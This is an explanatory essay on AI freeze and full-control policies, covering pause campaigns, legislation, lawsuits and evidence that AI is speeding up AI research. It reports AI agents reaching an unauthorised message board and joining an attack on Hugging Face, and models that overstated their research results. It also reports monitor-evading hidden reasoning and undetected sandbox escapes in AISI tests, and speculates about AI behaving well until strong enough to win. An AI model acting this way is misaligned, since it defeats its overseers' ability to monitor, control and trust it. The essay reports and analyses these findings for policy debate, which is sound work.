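# Freezing or Fully Controlling AI: The Arguments For and Against

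## What are freeze and full-control policies?

A freeze policy stops everyone it covers from developing artificial intelligence (AI), either entirely or beyond a set limit, for a fixed term or indefinitely. A full-control policy lets development continue, but only with the permission of a single authority that can observe all significant AI work. Most people who propose either policy fear that AI is improving faster than governments, courts and AI companies can notice and correct mistakes.

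Supporters of these policies fear a runaway technology, one whose growth speeds its own further growth faster than institutions can correct the harm. AI could become one because AI systems can help with AI research, so each generation may shorten the wait for the next. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argued that once AI systems match human AI researchers, the likely result is "a runaway in AI capability", and that this had arguably already begun.

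Many proposals set their limits in compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model performs well. Engineers measure compute in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but is busy only 40% of the time. The run takes 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A legal cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have ended it on day 29. Compute limits appeal to regulators because they can count chips and days before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But compute is only a proxy for how powerful the model will be, because training methods improve and the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

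Other proposals name a level of ability instead, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their supporters worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. Campaigners also use the phrase for smaller, shorter events. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions) got onto an unauthorised message board at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on the software company Hugging Face, as Tech Times UK reported in *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

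### From Butler to the lawsuit of 2026

The idea of a freeze is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country with no advanced machinery. Centuries earlier, a professor there had argued that machines were evolving faster than living things and would eventually replace people. His readers destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years and banned new inventions, amid a long civil war between machinists and anti-machinists. Butler had been reading Darwin and was at least half joking.

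The modern campaign dates from 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would then enforce. The Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the letter did not seek to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market.

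More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading lab paused in response and no government imposed a moratorium. Later that year, an organiser in the effective altruism movement hosted a debate on pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous, and none of them would defend the letter's proposal for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of that debate, gives two main reasons. The labs would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and after the pause everyone would be roughly back where they started. According to this account, people had signed to show support for various stronger positions.

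The Institute's next proposal, launched on 22 October 2025, set conditions instead of a time limit. The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supports doing so. It specifies no compute threshold or means of enforcement. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. However, the demand would have the same effect as a ban until someone could meet it.

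In a poll the Institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which is not quite what the poll measured. No government adopted the prohibition, but the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) published a draft bill in March 2026 that quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and researchers have drafted a treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice.

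Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, became the most prominent American politician to take up the cause. In August 2026 he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development and warning that the Senate would act if they did not (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). By then more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international effort to pace development. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on 23 September.

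The bill has three working parts, which Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, sets out:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence;
- a temporary pause on the most advanced AI development, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- after that, federal approval before anyone may deploy an advanced system.

Individuals who break the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Some people in the industry think current models already reach it, so on a literal reading the permanent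 ban might cover products now on sale.

Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. Democrats won back control of Congress in November, which may improve the chances of this bill or a milder measure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose description of the July incident Sanders had quoted, wrote in reply to Sanders that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause with a specific purpose, such as making sure that the systems about to speed up AI research are well monitored and reliably aligned with human aims.

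Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards. In October, eight states also sued OpenAI, asking, among other things, for an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

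Four nonprofits filed the widest suit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders at length. One of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs also say the companies expect a "runaway process" in which AI becomes superhumanly powerful and uncontrollable at the same time. Accounts differ on which models the request covers. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes a request to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, while Claims Journal describes one limited to the most advanced models.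 No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) the day after the filing.

Six days after the suit, Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and the protein-structure system AlphaFold, and let labs keep selling access to their existing models. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who was on the same panel, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

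### The scale of proposals

These proposals vary too much to sort well by whether they are for or against a pause. The table arranges the main types from a total freeze to total control. The last row draws on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a global halt. MIRI's *Summary* of possible government responses to AI describes a US national project, possibly run like the wartime Manhattan Project, and rejects it as far too dangerous.

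| Type of rule | What it stops | What may continue | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all AI work | All AI research and use | Nothing | None since 2023; Butler's fictional country comes closest |
| Ban beyond a limit | Training above a compute cap, or systems above a stated ability | Existing models and narrow AI | The 2025 statement; Aguirre's compute caps; Hendrycks's indefinite pause |
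| Fixed-term pause | Training of more powerful models, until a set date | Everything else | The 2023 letter |
| Conditional pause | Development, from a stated danger sign until a stated safety condition | Normal work until the sign appears | The labs' own promises to stop |
| Licensing | Whatever a regulator has not approved | Approved systems | The approval stage of the Sanders–Casar bill |
| Single permitted project | Advanced AI work by anyone else | The project's own work | The national project that MIRI describes |

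The policies in the table are ordered by how much discretion officials have, not by strictness, since those at both ends are very strict. Officials have no discretion under a total ban, because a fixed rule covers every case, while under a single project they decide every case and may have no fixed rule to follow.

Real proposals often combine several rows. The Sanders–Casar bill is a ban beyond a limit, then a pause, then licensing. Conditional pauses also differ in their conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing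 too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also from Sanders' office. OpenAI's pause after the Florida motion is the closest anyone has come to a conditional pause in practice, though as reported it had no measurable test for when training could restart.

"Freeze everything" and "control everything" are the ends of a scale, and hardly anyone campaigns for either. Most advocates exempt the systems that people already use. Aguirre wants to keep and improve what he calls Tool AI, meaning systems that may be very capable but do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. MIRI's researchers would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine even during a long global moratorium. But some participants in the 2023 debate wanted to undo progress back to before GPT-4, and the Sanders–Casar bill's wide definition may leave little exempt.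 An objection to a total ban need not apply to more limited proposals. For example, the objection that a freeze would deprive patients of medical AI is a good argument against a total ban but has almost no force against Hendrycks's proposal.

Hodak's objection does apply to policies in the middle. Any limit on training needs someone to check who is training what, so a freeze requires some of the same oversight as full control. MIRI's researchers openly accept this. They would first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to monitor AI projects worldwide and shut them down, and would then probably use it to halt development of the most advanced systems. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about the practical question of how much monitoring a given limit requires.

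### The critics' alternative

Critics of both policies object that each aims at a fixed state while the technology keeps changing. Many of them want something closer to a controlled equilibrium, in which a technology keeps changing while feedback holds its pace and risks within chosen limits. The phrase is only descriptive and has no settled meaning in the literature. Feedback is an effect that influences its own cause. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, while negative feedback counteracts a change.

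A household thermostat works by negative feedback. Set to 20 degrees, it might turn the heater on at 19 and off at 21, so the temperature keeps changing but stays within a narrow range. A freeze policy would be like disconnecting the heater, and full control would be like letting nobody turn it on without a caretaker's consent.

Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, proposes an approach to AI based on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and control. He presents it as a middle way between Western calls for a moratorium and what he sees as Chinese confidence in state planning. It has three steps: plan (choose a goal), quantify (decide what to measure) and steer (correct course as the measurements come in). He does not address the hard questions of what to measure and who should steer.

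Correcting AI policy as problems appear is hard because, like a thermostat, it depends on accurate, timely readings and a system that responds to the controls. If a heater warms a room by 4 degrees an hour and the reading arrives half an hour late, the room overshoots its setting by 2 degrees. AI has no agreed measure of danger, laws can take years to pass, and losing control of AI would be like having a heater that doesn't respond to the switch. Supporters of a freeze therefore doubt that correction can work. Defenders of correction reply that measurement and control can improve, and that a limit nobody can revise will eventually be in the wrong place.

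## Why might AI development outrun the institutions that govern it?

Both policies respond to the fear that AI will outpace the institutions meant to correct it, which could happen in three ways. AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, companies that slow down may lose ground to competitors, and institutions may respond too late. A binding agreement among the main developers would solve the problem if competition were the only cause, and better monitoring and faster procedures might be enough if the only cause were slow institutions. Both remedies become harder if AI speeds up its own development, because there is less time to put them in place.

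### A model of AI that speeds up AI research

A simple model of this feedback has one equation:

dA/dt = c·A^φ

Here A is the level of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and c is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly current capability contributes to further growth.

- If φ is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before. Better AI may still help research, but not enough to keep up the percentage rate of growth.
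- If φ equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, like compound interest.
- If φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

This example uses A = 1 at the start, c = 0.7 per year and φ = 1.2, which are illustrative values and not estimates for real AI. Dividing both sides by A^1.2 and integrating gives A^−0.2 = 1 − 0.14t, where t is the time in years. The right-hand side reaches zero when t = 1/0.14, so A diverges after about 7.1 years. The first doubling takes about 11 months and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.1 years.

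| Years from start | A if φ = 0.8 | A if φ = 1 | A if φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| 6 | 21 | 67 | about 9,500 |
| 7 | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |

After one year the three curves are so close that they would be hard to tell apart using real data. The date of divergence is also very sensitive to φ, moving from 7 years to nearly 29 when φ is lowered from 1.2 to 1.05.

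The model also defines "outrunning" fairly precisely. Suppose institutions always respond one year late. If φ = 1, capability doubles during the delay, whenever it occurs. If φ = 1.2, capability grows 2.4-fold between years 1 and 2 but 23-fold between years 5 and 6, so institutions fall further behind even if they never get slower. If φ = 0.8, the same delay matters less each year.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They write that in finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before it would become infinite, bending the curve into an S shape. AI research needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments, which better software alone does not supply. New ideas also tend to get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

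But a bottleneck can slow growth too late to help institutions. Multiplying the growth rate in the example by (1 − A/1,000) puts a ceiling of 1,000 on A, but A still reaches 500 after about 5.4 years, only four months later than it would have without the ceiling. Nobody knows at what point frictions will start to slow AI development, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

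METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this feedback at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

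METR mainly measured progress with an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

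The acceleration is more certain than its cause. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but said it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet carry out the most important parts of model training on its own. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

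If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on both training compute and software efficiency, so if only software accelerates, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making software progress twice as fast takes four times as much labour, and making it three times as fast takes nine times as much. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Some Anthropic staff gave figures as high as twelve in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight.

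Cotra rightly presents this as alarming, but her figures also show bottlenecks, since a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles progress.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. When he counts that compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the question, because compute for experiments can grow faster even if the largest training runs do not. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would slow the feedback more than METR's figure implies.

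Past acceleration also doesn't guarantee that the feedback will sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately strengthen the case for runaway growth after that, because a shortage of compute could still weaken the second step. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes, however, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

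### The break in OpenAI's data

A second set of data comes from OpenAI. In pretraining, a company trains a model to predict text before teaching it to answer questions or write software. The pretraining loss measures the errors in those predictions, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which it had kept out of their training (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

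In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast.

That looks like the start of a runaway, but it may have a more ordinary explanation. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the compute that had built up in the meantime. In that case the line is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it should flatten. The published data cannot yet rule this out.

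Loss is also only a partial measure of capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about what loss leaves out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Conversely, the break in OpenAI's losses does not appear in general capability indexes. METR researchers hypothesized in December that differences in how well models use long outputs might hide the gain (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

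AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared four measures of capability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth showed no speed-up. Epoch AI linked the acceleration to several changes that arrived together, including more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer.

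### A test that the models failed

Epoch AI also produced the best evidence that AI cannot yet do AI research by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models a problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper neither model had seen. The researchers had invented a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The AI models had to find their own improvement that worked as well, and they could spend thousands of dollars on computing time for experiments. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results.

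This fits with METR's findings better than it first appears to, because METR estimated how much AI speeds up research that humans and AI do together, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could do one project without human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had it carry out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Sol could apply known methods to a large job but could not invent a good new method.

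The test covers a single invention, and a model might do much better or worse on another. It also goes out of date quickly. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so Epoch AI will need a new invention for each generation of models. The result is good evidence that the feedback still depended on human researchers in October 2026, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

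### Why companies rarely slow down alone

Competition would push developers forward even if AI contributed nothing to AI research. A company that delays a model loses customers, staff and investment immediately, while everyone shares the gain in safety, including its rivals. Suppose five equally advanced companies each create a fifth of the danger. If one stops, it removes at most a fifth, and less if its customers and researchers move to the other four, but it bears all the losses from stopping. A binding agreement could change these incentives, provided the parties could check that everyone was complying.

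The companies' recent behaviour fits this account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. This is what one would expect from a company that wants everyone to slow down but believes it cannot do so alone, though one could also call it hypocrisy. The pressure can be overcome, however. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's attorney general went to court.

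Competition also keeps information from the people who would have to correct mistakes. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The data that best show how fast AI is improving are often the most useful to rivals, so regulators cannot count on companies to volunteer them.

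### Why institutions respond late

To correct a problem with a technology, a government has to notice the problem, agree on a response, write a rule and get people to follow it. AI keeps improving during every step. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round the result down from 11.25. At that rate, if a law takes two years to pass, developers will have a hundred times as much effective compute by then as when drafting began. The law might still work, but any figures in it based on the earlier systems will probably be out of date.

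Even the company that builds an AI system can be slow to recognise how capable it is. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version stated this with less confidence, giving a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

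In a securities filing of 10 November, nearly four months after that date, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the uncertainty did no known harm. But Anthropic had all the internal data and a written threshold to compare them with, and a regulator with neither would probably have taken longer.

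Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that societies have survived with inconsistent values and badly matched rules because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error. In their view, AI with general human-level abilities would shrink that margin by removing the delays that human thought and organisation impose. The argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much delay any particular institution can tolerate.

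### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments can be late even when their procedures are quick. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to technologies in general. Early on, a technology is easy to change because few people depend on it and little money is tied up in it, but nobody yet knows which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

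Cars illustrate this. In 1900 a city could have restricted them with little disruption, but nobody could have predicted the smog, traffic deaths or sprawling suburbs they would bring. These effects were measurable by 1970, but by then millions of people could not get to work without driving.

When a technology develops slowly, there may be a period when people understand its main harms and can still fix them easily. Faster AI development could shorten that period. Supporters of a freeze conclude that governments must act before they fully understand the danger, because they may not be able to later. Critics accept Collingridge's dilemma but argue that rules written without that understanding will probably restrict the wrong things and should therefore be easy to revise. Collingridge himself favoured technologies and decisions that people could easily correct after discovering a mistake.

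AI can be easy or hard to change after release, so it does not fit neatly on either side of the dilemma. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain, restrict or withdraw it within days. But if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall all the copies. Loss of control would be the extreme case, in which people learned what needed fixing only after they had lost the power to fix it.

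### Can correction keep up?

The evidence for acceleration is fairly strong, at least at Anthropic and on tasks with clear answers. Every version of METR's benchmark analysis gave a figure above 1, although the lowest was only 1.1. But one period of faster progress is not enough to determine φ. So far, a single jump to a higher speed followed by steady growth would look much the same as the start of a hyperbolic curve. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see whether the speed keeps rising, and with φ = 1.2 much of the increase would come near the end. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year is explicitly conditional on the acceleration compounding.

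None of these measurements covers how quickly problems are corrected, and that speed can change too. METR published its assessment one week after its team finished its work at Anthropic. OpenAI paused training in response to a motion before any judge had ruled on it. Governments could require continuous access for evaluators, give regulators the power to act within days and use AI to help monitor AI. Technology may also spread more slowly than it improves in the laboratory, as critics who regard AI as a "normal technology" emphasise.

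Supporters of a freeze can accept all of this and still be right about the danger. Late correction works for mistakes that leave people able to try again, such as a faulty product or a badly drafted rule, but not for a mistake that destroys the ability to correct anything. Their case therefore also requires that such a mistake is likely to happen before institutions become fast enough to prevent it. That likelihood depends on how dangerous the next systems are and how well people can control them, so a growth curve cannot establish it.

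## What is the case for a freeze, and how long a delay does it justify?

Supporters of a freeze have to show that waiting would make disaster less likely, and by enough to justify what would be lost by waiting. Their five main arguments give reasons to delay but don't establish how long the delay should be. That depends mostly on how fast the danger falls and how many people die of other causes in the meantime.

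### Some errors are permanent

1. People usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong.
2. This works only if the failure leaves them able to fix anything.
3. Losing control of a superintelligence would not.
4. Therefore nobody should build one until they can get it right the first time.

After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and later aircraft were safer as a result. If an AI disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate it and make later systems safer.

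The third premise is the most disputed. People who expect AI to improve gradually think that developers will learn enough from smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, to prevent a fatal one. Supporters of a freeze reply that an AI system with aims of its own would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so the smaller failures might not resemble the fatal one.

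The best objection to a freeze is that delay also does irreversible harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, where a patient who keeps waiting for a better surgeon may die first, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

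Ordinary deaths during a year are permanent for those who die, but humanity can still choose again the next year, which it could not do after extinction. How much this difference matters depends largely on whether one counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

### Safety research is behind

1. Developers need to know how to control each generation of AI before they build it.
2. Learning this takes time, and AI is improving faster than the methods for controlling it.
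3. A freeze would hold AI still while safety research continued.
4. Therefore a freeze would let safety research catch up.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks critics often avoid this argument. If they accept that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still refuse to, he says their position in those cases amounts to "our plan is to die".

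The best recent evidence for the second premise comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release. AISI studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading the second model's actions, the reasoning it writes down before acting, or both.

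AISI warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight was likely to erode, and then tracked it in its tests. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), describes the tests in more detail. In one, researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take six. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little if the model can do this much without writing it down.

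In another test, researchers had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor that saw only their actions watched for escapes. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A newer, unnamed model succeeded undetected in 32% of its attempts, so the rate has not risen with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

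Ifeng adds that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own. OpenAI's own tests also found a decline. Its documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) found more broadly that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

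This is good evidence that one important safety method is becoming less effective as models become more capable. A freeze at today's level would probably stop that decline. But it would not necessarily produce better methods, and critics object most strongly to the third premise. Researchers may learn to control advanced AI mainly by studying advanced AI, and AI models may end up doing much of the safety research themselves. If so, a freeze would also slow the research it is meant to help.

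### Waiting keeps the choice open

1. A society that waits can still build superintelligence later.
2. A society that builds it may be unable to go back.
3. Waiting brings information about whether it is safe.
4. Therefore waiting has some value even for people who expect AI to go well.

Delay has what economists call option value if developers can use what they learn while waiting to decide whether to launch. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the first superintelligence would kill everyone, and that 0.75% of people die of other causes each year. If developers launch it now, each person has an 80% chance of surviving. If they instead wait two years for a test that catches half of all dangerous systems, and abandon any system that fails, the risk from AI falls to 10%. Each person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then 0.985 × 0.9, or about 89%, so even a mediocre test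 is worth waiting for. If developers learn nothing during the wait, the chance is 0.985 × 0.8, or about 79%, slightly worse than launching at once.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. Its decision-maker does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and learns about it from imperfect tests as safety work proceeds. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing the tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. This supports a conditional pause more than a fixed-term one.

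The argument is also stronger for developing the ability to stop than for stopping now. Carlsmith calls developing this ability "building the brakes", and he thinks the case for it is strong even for people who are unsure whether they will ever need to use it.

Bostrom challenges the first premise, warning that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. The people in charge might keep postponing the launch, especially if a single international body made the decision and its members were neither very old nor very ill. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, calls this worry strange in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She compares it to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about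 it.

Grace's reply is convincing about forgetting but less convincing about politics, because a society can remember a technology and still keep it illegal.

### The public has not consented

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a risk of death.
2. Nobody should impose a serious risk on other people without their agreement, given directly or through a legitimate political process.
3. The public has not agreed to this one.
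4. Therefore developers should stop until it does.

The second premise has to be about serious risks, because drivers and airlines impose small ones on strangers every day. Elected governments set the rules for driving and flying, but most AI development has no comparable rules. Carlsmith thinks that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He says it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear standards. This licensing requirement would act as a freeze until a company qualified.

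In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, most Americans wanted superintelligence delayed, which gives the third premise some support. But Americans are only about 4% of the people exposed to the risk.

But a freeze also affects people who have not agreed to it. Someone with a terminal illness might reasonably accept a large risk for a chance of a cure. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor would generally benefit personally from an earlier launch than comfortable, healthy people would, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor launching sooner. He acknowledges that their actual wishes may differ, since a grandmother, for example, may care more about her grandchildren's safety than her own lifespan.

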